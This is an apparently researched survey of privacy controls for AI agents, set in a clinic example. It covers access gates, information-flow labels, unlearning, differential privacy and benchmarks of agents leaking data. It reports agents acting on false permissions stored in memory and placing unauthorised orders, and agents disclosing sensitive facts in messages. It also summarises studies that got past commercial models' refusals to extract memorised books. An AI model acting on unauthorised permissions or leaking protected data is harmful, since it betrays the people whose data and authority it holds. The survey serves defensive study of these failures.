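Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,200 cases in three agent frameworks. A case counted as a success if the saved material contained what the task required and nothing unauthorised. Purpose IR succeeded in 83.3% of cases and FIDES in 55.8%. Both protected privacy in about 99% of cases, so Purpose IR's advantage was in usefulness. On PrivacyLens, which tests the messages an agent sends, Purpose IR was both safe and helpful in 77.3% of cases, compared with 34.1% for FIDES. FIDES passed the privacy test more often (95.9% against 86.6%) but was helpful in only 37.3% of cases.

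The guarantee covers only the compiled program, and the compiler can produce the wrong program for a request. On 300 requests that required several linked steps, it produced the right program for 194 with a model of 0.8 billion parameters and for 288 with one of 27 billion. The program's purpose also comes from the user's words. If the clerk asked for the text of the mental-health note, a correctly compiled program would release it, so the clinic would still need a gate.

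### Fewer tools for each request

An agent can't email a note if it has no email tool, so *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) narrows the agent's tools for each request. A program derives a short-lived certificate from the user's message, hides the tools the request doesn't call for and checks the details of each proposed action. If the doctor asks for a summary of this week's visits, the agent gets the reading tool but not the export tool. Text in an attachment can't widen what the certificate allows, and no certificate can exceed the user's existing permissions.

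With correct certificates supplied in advance, the share of synthetic tasks that exposed an unneeded tool or left an unsafe route open fell from 100% to zero. Zhu and Wang then ran 306 trials with real models. The system executed no unsafe actions, but it accepted unsafe proposals as drafts at rates of 9–27%. Stricter processing removed these drafts but made the system substantially less useful. The main weakness was imprecise certificates, since a vague one can authorise more than the user asked for.

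### How memory can create a permission

Agents that work for weeks may store permissions in memory along with everything else, and this can go wrong without any attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, by Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), gives the example of a buyer with permission to order lunches and coffee from one supplier for up to $6,000. An approver later restricts this to lunches. Then a purchasing record, which cannot grant permissions, lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent stores the phrase in memory as a permission and places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

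Cerruti and colleagues had seven models write memories and two others act on them, in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. The worst results came from structured memories that the writer updated after each batch of messages without rereading the history. These memories wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. When a memory contained a false permission, the acting model followed it 99.0% of the time. Averaged over the three fields, agents carried out 27.7% of unauthorised requests with these memories, compared with 0.8% when the writer built the memory from the full history at once.

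Rebuilding the memory after every three batches reduced the average to 4.3%, but the timing mattered. In one procurement test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild. An instruction to record only what an authorised approver had granted reduced failures in procurement and finance but almost doubled them in cybersecurity, from 10.5% to 20.4%.

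Trust labels could help here, because a program could use them to refuse any permission whose source had no right to grant it. They wouldn't catch a real permission recorded with the wrong scope or expiry date. The clinic would do better to keep permissions out of the agent's memory and look them up in its permissions service each time.

### When labels pile up

The usual objection to information-flow control is that labels only become stricter. If an agent starts with the readers R₀ and then reads items with readers A₁ to Aₙ, its context ends with

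R₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

By lunchtime, the doctor's agent may have read data from every part of the clinic and so be unable to write to anyone but the doctor. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can never remove this restriction.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) examined how far better design can help. They simulated groups of agents sharing thousands of artificial tasks, without running any language model, and counted the tool calls made under a high-sensitivity label. There were fewer of these calls when agents could pass data directly to one another instead of through a coordinator, which picks up every label on the data it passes along. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the number. The clinic could do this by having one agent handle therapy notes and another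 handle appointments and bills.

Adding more agents also reduced the problem, but every connection between agents needs monitoring. Five agents that all communicate with one another have 10 connections, and twenty have 190. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls under the strict label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a way to remove labels is necessary.

APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, keeps labels from accumulating by reading sensitive data in a temporary branch. The branch starts with the main agent's label, reads a note, returns an answer in a fixed form such as a number of minutes, and disappears. The main agent never sees the rest of the note. In tests on simulated office work with GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of tasks. It completed 56.5% without branches and 35% without suggestions for resolving a block. No attack succeeded against any of these versions.

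Others would make the labels themselves less strict. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds which inputs influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about its source. Such estimates could let many harmless messages through, but a wrong one could release a secret.

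### Who may remove a label

A branch that returns "60 minutes" still discloses something about the note. Kravchenko and colleagues state that a fixed form limits how much can leak but doesn't make the answer public. Somebody has to decide that the clerk may know the length of a therapy session, which security researchers call declassification. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), they sort the rules for declassification by what is released, who may release it, where and when.

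In APPA, each approval to release data covers one exact action. If the doctor approves an email telling the clerk that the visit lasted an hour, the agent can send that email to that clerk. It can't change the text, add a recipient or use the approval again, and the note's label doesn't change. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the organisation sets in advance what each may approve.

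Kolluri and colleagues also chose to have users approve individual actions rather than declassify data in general, because whether a release is proper depends so much on the situation. The drawback is that users have to answer many questions, and a doctor who has to approve forty emails a day will soon approve them without reading. FLOWSEAL avoids this by having a model make most of the decisions, but the model makes some errors.

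In a clinic, fixed rules could cover the routine cases. A program could copy the billing code and appointment length into a standard form for the clerk, and the clinic would need to approve that form only once. The doctor would then decide only about unusual messages, such as the letter to the physiotherapist. The doctor would still have to judge what may be disclosed, but could see the exact text and the recipient when doing so.

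### Can anyone verify a purpose?

Purpose tags and certificates both start from what the user says. Zhu and Wang define intent as the request the user expresses, because software can't observe what the user has in mind. A doctor who wants a note for a study can say it is for treatment, and the request may be worded identically for both purposes.

The clinic can check whether the doctor belongs to the patient's care team, whether the patient has an appointment this week, or whether a review board has approved the study. These checks make a false declaration harder, though a doctor who both treats a patient and studies the patient's illness would pass them all.

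Labels could also restrict data to the purpose declared for it. If the clinic released the note for treatment, the copy and any summary of it could carry the label {treatment}. The doctor would still get the note by making the false declaration, but the agent could not add the note or its summary to the research spreadsheet. The systems described here mostly track readers and trust, not legal purposes, so nobody has shown how well this would work in a clinic.

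It would also work only inside the system. *Agent libOS* acknowledges that it can't control what a recipient does with data after delivery. A doctor can read the note on the screen and type the details into another program. The clinic would have to look for that afterwards, for example by searching its logs for doctors who declared treatment as the purpose for patients they never saw.

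## Can data a model has learned be withheld or removed?

Gates and labels control which records a model reads, but not what it has already learned. Suppose the clinic fine-tuned its assistant for doctors on ten years of mental-health notes, and now wants nurses to use it too. The clinic can try to make the model withhold what it learned from the notes, or try to remove that information from the model.

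### Measuring memorisation

The usual test for memorization gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce people's contact details and copyrighted text, as *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) recounts. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues got around ChatGPT's safeguards and extracted training text from it, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

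A yes-or-no test misses text that a model produces only some of the time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated how likely the exact continuation was. If x is the opening and y₁ to y₅₀ are the tokens that follow it, the probability is

p = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y₅₀ | x, y₁, …, y₄₉)

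A model that gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 90% chance will produce the whole passage with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. Reaching that threshold requires an average of about 87% per token, which almost never happens with text the model hasn't memorised.

A model can reproduce a short passage it has not memorised, because a good model can guess the words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with similar passages written after its training ended. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore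 ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

A clinic testing its own model needs the same comparison. Any medical model might complete "the patient was advised to return in" with "two weeks", so the clinic should also test notes written after training.

### Extracting books and personal details

A model's average memorisation rate is a poor guide to how much of a particular text it has memorised. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given just the opening words of the Harry Potter book, the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, could be extracted. Likewise, a patient could not learn from an average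 leakage rate for the clinic's notes whether the model had memorised their own.

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial models' safeguards against reciting books. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Did they have to bypass a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
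| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, extracted 10% or less of the book. Newer models have replaced all four, and the results show what was possible then rather than how often extraction happens now.

Therapy notes are much less widely known than Harry Potter, and *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the clinic's problem by training models on ordinary web text with artificial biographies inserted. Each biography listed details such as a birthday, university and email address, and the researchers varied how often it appeared. When a biography appeared 16 times, someone who knew the rest of it could almost always use the larger model to pick out a missing detail from a list. Someone who knew only the name did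 much worse.

Clinic staff are closer to the well-informed attacker, since a nurse may already know a patient's age, address and appointment times, and need only the diagnosis. Wei and colleagues also found that models could reveal details from biographies they had seen only in paraphrase. A filter that blocks exact quotations from the notes would miss these leaks.

### What raises memorisation

Wei and colleagues could measure what causes memorisation because they controlled the training data. Repetition increased memorisation, but its effect depended on the size of the whole collection. A password that appears once in a small collection is easier for a model to memorise than the same password in a large one. The model with 8 billion parameters memorised text after fewer repetitions than the one with 1 billion. Models forgot biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training,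 and memorised more than usual of those that appeared only in the last quarter.

These results are discouraging for fine-tuning, in which a model sees a small collection at the end of training. But Wei and colleagues studied the initial training, and fine-tuning may work differently. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether a fine-tuned model would reveal it. Removing duplicate notes is sensible but may therefore not be enough. The paper also found more extraction in English and Spanish than in German, Italian or Swedish, so a German clinic shouldn't rely on tests done in English.

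Longer prompts also reveal more. For some books, Cooper and colleagues couldn't extract certain passages with 50 tokens of preceding text but could with several hundred. Someone who already has half of a note therefore has a better chance of extracting the other half.

### What a failed extraction does not prove

A model may have memorised text that an attack fails to extract. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared memorisation with extraction using *The Da Vinci Code*. They treated a passage as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than it gave any original passage in a later book by the same author, which the model couldn't have seen. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker making 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of it word for word.

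Some of the remaining passages had probabilities near 10⁻²¹ per attempt. The chance of generating a passage with probability p at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 95% chance would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

A nurse typing questions would never get such a passage in this way. However, the calculation holds only for one version of the model and one way of asking. A different prompt or further training can raise the probability. So a clinic that tells a regulator its model is anonymous because an attack failed has to explain why other likely attacks would fail too.

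### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and it works well against someone who simply asks. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 books tested in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). After fine-tuning on an ordinary creative-writing task, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single runs of more than 460 words.

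Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect, but artificial stories had very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text like that used in a model's original training restores access to what the model learned during that training.

The 85–90% figure includes matches as short as five words. When the researchers tested authors outside the fine-tuning data, runs of five to nine words made up about 77% of the matched text, and runs of 50 words or more made up about 6%. Chance matches in their controls were well below these results, but the long runs are better evidence than the short ones.

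Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both with and without the training that turns it into an assistant, which allows a direct comparison. The original version readily reproduced books, while the assistant version reproduced very little of them. Fine-tuning the assistant version on Murakami's writing recovered most of the lost text, so the assistant training had hidden the books without removing them.

A nurse who can only chat with the clinic's model can't fine-tune it, but the clinic might fine-tune it for other reasons and unintentionally make the notes easier to extract.

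### Unlearning

The goal of unlearning is to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. A common method is to train the model to do worse on the data it should forget while keeping its performance on other data steady. This takes far less computation than retraining it from scratch.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the trained weights, and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

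I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In the clinic, this means that if the patient had received a different diagnosis, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way.

To see whether unlearning methods meet this standard, Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained them on four-fifths of those facts, and tested them on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help with the year of another, so any improvement had to come from knowledge still in the weights. The retrained models regained at least 88% of their earlier accuracy on facts learned in the original training, though some of that accuracy came from guessing, because the questions were multiple choice.

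Research since then has mostly confirmed this:

- *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that 200 steps of fine-tuning brought back nearly all the unlearned biology knowledge it tested.
- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that even harmless training on an unrelated task can undo unlearning.
- *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that a model was supposed to have lost.
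- *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored far better than its rivals at forgetting, but the gains shrank after retraining on the forgotten data.

Facts that a model learned in fine-tuning, as the clinic's model learned the notes, can sometimes be recovered after unlearning. Deeb and Roger found that models recovered such facts less readily than facts from the original training. But in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on the personal details of 400 invented people and then applied five unlearning methods. After one of these, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but auditors with access to the weights could still recover up to 97% of the postcodes because the unlearning had left traces of the right answers.

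Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and earlier research found that this can restore unlearned text. In Hu and colleagues' tests, compression restored little personal data. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method that kept word-for-word recall low after compression, although some knowledge of the unlearned news articles returned.

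A few methods resist retraining better. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods reduced accuracy on forgotten material to below 0.40, where guessing would score 0.35. After five rounds of retraining, most were back at about 0.50, while the paper's own method stayed below 0.40. But the method's designers chose the attack, and resistance to one attack doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

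*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that suppresses the unwanted knowledge in one model, then trains a new model to imitate that model's answers. The new model never learns directly from the forgotten data, so it has less of that knowledge to recover. But training a new model from scratch uses most of the compute that unlearning was meant to save. A variant that partly scrambles the old weights instead of starting afresh needs less compute, but retraining restores the forgotten knowledge more easily.

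How much this matters depends on who has the weights. If the clinic publishes its model, anyone can retrain it. If it keeps the model on its own servers and gives staff only a chat window, it can reapply the unlearning after each update. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests this would take little compute. The nurse would then rarely see anything from the notes, but the clinic couldn't truthfully tell the patient that it had deleted their data from the model.

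### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model learns in the first place. It guarantees that a procedure's output is nearly the same whether or not the data includes one particular person or example, as Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* puts it. Formally, let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two data sets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

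Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, including one record in the training data can make any result at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely. If an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the model was trained on a certain patient's record, studying the model could raise that estimate to at most about 45%.

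Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far each example can change the weights at each training step and then adding random noise. Google used this method throughout the training of VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. Their report counts repeated sequences separately. In general, the limit for k related records is e^(kε), so with ε = 2, five copies of a note raise it from 7.4 to about 22,000. A clinic may mention a patient's depression in forty notes, so it should treat all of a patient's records as one unit.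 Sinha and McKenna agree that protecting each user is better when the data clearly divides by user.

VaultGemma was much less capable than a similar model trained without this protection. The scores below are percentages on standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
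| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google detected no memorisation when it tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages. But it chose the passages at random, so most of them probably appeared only once in the training data. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* instead tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained on the same mixture of data without differential privacy.

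Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. Diwan and colleagues didn't compare their passages with similar ones from outside the training data, so some of the 7.6% may be predictable text. They also found details of real people in two of 200 answers, but couldn't confirm that the details came from the training data.

Private training can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on Wikipedia articles that included recent AI topics. When they asked the model to write such articles itself, the source articles supported 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9% without seeing the articles at all, so at ε = 8 the fine-tuning had taught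 it nothing measurable about those topics. (The difference at ε = 16 was too small to be statistically reliable.)

Private models generated false facts in place of rare ones, which Ramesh and colleagues had expected them to leave out. A fact had to recur several times before the model learned it, and under stricter privacy limits the model failed to learn even facts that recurred more often. A clinic could accept this in a model that learns how to lay out a discharge summary, but not in one that fills in the diagnosis from memory.

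### Retraining without the data

The surest way to remove a note is to train the model again without it. For a large general model, this is prohibitively expensive, because removing one document means repeating the training on all the others. But if the clinic kept the model it started from, it has to repeat only the fine-tuning.

AdapterSwap further reduces the retraining needed by dividing the data among separate adapters. With k equal parts, removing one note means retraining on only 1/k of the data.

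The saving shrinks when several requests arrive together. If m requests each affect one of k parts at random, the expected number of parts to retrain is

k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^m)

With 20 parts and ten requests, that is about eight parts, so the clinic saves 60% of the work instead of 95%.

Dividing the data to control access can make deletion harder. If the clinic has one adapter for each type of record, a patient who wants everything deleted may have data in all of them, and the clinic would then have to retrain every one. If it divided the data by patient group instead, it would have fewer adapters to retrain, but each would mix data that the nurse may use with data that the nurse may not.

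### Serving the doctor and the nurse

Removing a medical note from a model removes it for everyone. That is right when the patient asks for the note to be erased, but not when a nurse is not allowed to see it and a doctor still needs it.

| Remedy | The doctor, who may use the note | The nurse, who may not |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training that depends on the user | Can still draw on the note | Usually gets a refusal, but the note still shapes the active weights |
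| Unlearning | Usually loses access too | Usually gets nothing, though traces may remain |
| Differential privacy | Can't rely on the model for details found in one record | Has the same strict limit on what the model can reveal |
| Retraining without the note | Can't get it from the model | Can't get it from the model |
| Separate weights for the notes | Uses the model with those weights on | Uses the model with those weights off |

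Only separate weights give the doctor and the nurse different access without relying on the model to withhold what it has learned. The clinic could also run one model for doctors and another, retrained without the notes, for nurses, but this is a more expensive way to separate the weights. Refusal training and unlearning make a leak less likely, and differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from one protected unit of data. None of these three methods can give the doctor a full therapy note and guarantee that the nurse gets none of it.

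Differential privacy may suit the clinic's researcher, who needs patterns across many patients and has no right to know who they are. The doctor usually needs a particular note, which the assistant can fetch from the store, so no model has to be trained on it.

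## Can a model decide who should see what?

A clinic that stores therapy notes and fetches them only when the doctor needs them still has to decide which staff may open each note. Anyone who writes a letter based on a note also has to decide which facts the recipient should get. Most of the evidence on how well models make these decisions is about what to include in letters and other messages.

### Messages at work

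*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 invented office tasks, such as reporting to a superior or writing to an outside partner. In each task, an agent searched simulated emails, chats and meeting records to write a message. These records normally held four facts that the message needed and four that the recipient should not get, surrounded by ordinary text. A message counted as a violation if it disclosed any of the sensitive facts. The table gives the results for five of the models.

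| Model | Messages with a violation | Sensitive facts disclosed | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 13.4% | 92.8% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but it left out almost half of the facts its messages needed. Messages that included more of the necessary facts generally disclosed more sensitive ones too.

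GPT-5's leaks were clustered in certain tasks. If it had disclosed each of the four sensitive facts independently with a probability of 11.2%, about 38% of its messages (1 − 0.888⁴) would have contained at least one. Only 27.8% did, so some tasks produced several leaks and most produced none.

Models disclosed more to superiors than to subordinates and were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models can roughly identify risky recipients but struggle to match particular facts to particular roles. For example, in a negotiation, a model may tell the other side the worst price its user would accept.

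The wording of the request also matters. When the user listed places to look without first checking them for sensitive material, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled and its messages included fewer of the necessary facts. A doctor who tells the assistant to use "the visit summary and my therapy notes" could cause this without meaning to.

### Does a larger model leak less?

Fu and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-4.1 and found that the larger ones included more of the necessary facts but also leaked more. An earlier benchmark, *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), gave models an average of 147 facts about an invented person and asked them to write to about 46 recipients, such as a landlord or a bank's loan officer. It measured the share of facts that a model revealed to someone who should not have them at least once in five attempts at each message. Unlike the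 GPT-4.1 models, the Qwen-3 models at first leaked less as they increased in size from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, while including more of the necessary facts, but then both measures stopped improving.

Fu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Office records are long and untidy, so a small model may leak less only because it misses the secrets, while CIMemories presents each fact as a short separate statement. Larger models may also follow the user's request more closely, at the expense of unwritten norms. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has direct evidence yet, and each comparison covered only one family of models. Giving the small GPT-4.1 models the same facts as a short list would help test the first explanation. If they had merely missed the secrets in the office records, they should leak more from the list.

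The evidence on whether reasoning helps is just as mixed. Qwen-3 30B committed fewer violations on CIMemories when it reasoned before writing, but extra reasoning made only a slight difference for GPT-5 on CI-Work. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) turned CIMemories into conversations between two agents and found that reasoning versions of small Qwen3 models leaked slightly more. The leak rate for the 8-billion-parameter model was 2.2% with reasoning and 1.8% without.

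Mireshghallah and colleagues also measured how small error rates add up. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of a person's facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each task, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model disclosed different facts each time. A clinic therefore can't assume that because one letter is safe to send, the next one written from the same prompt will be too.

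Models usually picked the right subject but not the right details within it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts it needed, along with some it didn't. Some errors were much cruder, such as a message to an emergency room that mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus. Training can reduce these failures. *It Takes Two* reports that its method kept a small model's failure rate below 5% on this benchmark, compared with about 26% without training.

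### Tests built to provoke leaks

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests 15 agents on AgentCIBench, a set of 117 scenarios in a workspace with a calendar, messages, a to-do list and other apps. To create the scenarios, a search program repeatedly altered everyday requests and kept the versions in which other models both completed the task and leaked information. The resulting leak rates are useful for comparing agents but don't estimate how often agents leak information in ordinary use.

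On average, the agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios. Because an agent can avoid leaks by refusing to act, Goel and Gurevych also calculated leakage among the runs in which it attempted the task:

leakage when attempting = L / (1 − R)

Here L is the share of all scenarios with a leak and R is the share refused.

| Agent | Leaked, all scenarios | Refused | Leaked when attempting | Included everything needed |
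|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 82.9% | 2.6% | 85.1% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 96.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed most of the tasks, but their leakage differed by 84 percentage points. An organisation that chose an agent for its success at office work would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the agent leaks data.

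Claude Opus 4.7 did worse when it had to operate the apps itself, leaking in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message. In one leak, a user asked it to send a colleague a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. It sent all 12, including errands involving a vet and a plumber. That counted as a leak, though some people would blame the request, which literally asked for the remaining items.

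Simple instructions made a large difference. Goel and Gurevych tried three on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro:

- read only what the task requires;
- follow a four-point privacy checklist;
- name the recipient, and what is appropriate for that recipient, before writing.

Average leakage among attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents completed more tasks.

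Prompts helped much less in other tests. On CI-Work, telling GPT-5 to consider the sender, the recipient and each fact reduced violations only from 27.8% to 22.1%, and the share of necessary facts it included fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) converted 389 PrivacyLens cases into tasks on working email, chat and calendar software. A general privacy prompt lowered the average leak rate of five models on these tasks from 46.8% to 43.0%. The difference is probably due in part to the tests, because most AgentCIBench scenarios rely on a vague request, which a good instruction can clarify, and AgentCIBench's checklist closely matches what the benchmark counts as a leak.

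Wang and Zhang had more success with a separate model that audited each outgoing message. It had access to the user's instruction and the source of each fact, and it could let a fact through, make it less specific or block it. The average leak rate fell to 17.8%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Goel and Gurevych also tried an outside filter, but theirs had no information about the task. It reduced leaks but also removed facts that recipients needed, so the share of completed tasks fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. A checker seems to need the purpose of a message as well as its text.

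### Results for newer models

Researchers have since tested newer, much stronger models. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 tasks across 11 applications. The instructions never requested protected data but encouraged oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that readers could follow on its own. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked protected data in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 94.4%. Running each task five times raised the leak rates by 4–19 percentage points.

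The agents protected data that looks sensitive much better than data that is sensitive only in context. They leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and personal preferences in 84.7%. In one example, a human resources employee asked GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive record from the background check.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested several of 2026's leading models on 265 workplace scenarios in which multiple people share one AI system. When a single agent had all the data and a strong instruction to protect privacy, GPT-6 Astra used 19.3% of the facts it should have left out, GPT-5.6 Sol 24.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 40.3%. A fact counted if the agent used it in any of three runs. The figures measure what the agent selected for its decision, so some of those facts might not have reached the final message.

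Mistakes were much more common with facts that seemed relevant. GPT-5.6 Sol used only 0.2% of the personal facts that had nothing to do with the task. It used 35.7% of the private details attached to something it did need, such as the medical appointment that explains why an employee is unavailable at ten o'clock. It used 42.9% of the facts that looked useful but should have had no influence. A model with this pattern would probably leave the marriage out of the doctor's letter to the physiotherapist but might well name the antidepressant.

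Written limits on detail only partly control what a model reveals. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tested limits on how specific a model could be about matters such as a person's age, location or occupation. Models broke these limits more often when they had to hold back more levels of detail. Violations were most common for occupation and stayed below 3% for race and ethnicity. The models fully completed 91.7% of the tasks and refused 0.3%, so they rarely avoided violations by refusing.

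### Leaks between agents

When several agents share a task, much of the leakage occurs in the messages they send each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found leaks in 68.8% of messages between agents and 27.2% of final outputs. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

Giving each person a separate agent, with access only to that person's data, is a partial remedy. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average share of inappropriate facts used from 36.8% to 19.0%. But the agents then had to ask one another for information and often didn't get enough. Claude Fable 5.1 gathered 98.7% of the necessary facts when one agent had everyone's data and 67.5% when the agents were separate.

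Adding both private and shared memory let agents running GPT-5.6 Sol recover some of the missing facts, but it also exposed more data to the wrong users. The exposure rate rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instruction. Liu's audience rule for an agent's memory would address this problem because it doesn't rely on a model to judge what is relevant.

Longer conversations are riskier too. In Sharma and colleagues' dialogues, leakage rose up to threefold when conversations went from one turn to six. They tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the increase may differ for the leading models.

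### Filtering requests by role

A model can also decide whether a person in a given role should get an answer. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) compared a model-based filter with a fixed one on 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons. The game's character classes served as job roles, so a wizard could ask about a wizard's spells but not a cleric's. The model read plain descriptions of the roles and checked both the question and the answer. The fixed filter compared the user's role with tags on each document.

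With the best of four small models, the model-based filter handled 85% of 389 questions correctly and the fixed filter 91%. The filters differed more in how often they leaked data. The published precision and recall imply that the model-based filter let through about 23 of the 261 questions it should have stopped, and the fixed filter about five. In most of its errors, the fixed filter withheld something the user was allowed to have.

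The tags kept forbidden documents from the answering model, but information still leaked because the model sometimes answered from what it already knew about the game. A clinic would have this problem only if the model had been trained on the clinic's records. Lorenzo and colleagues value the model-based filter mainly because an administrator can change a role by rewriting its description. They accept that the filter's error rate could be too high where access rules must be absolute.

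### When a model writes the access lists
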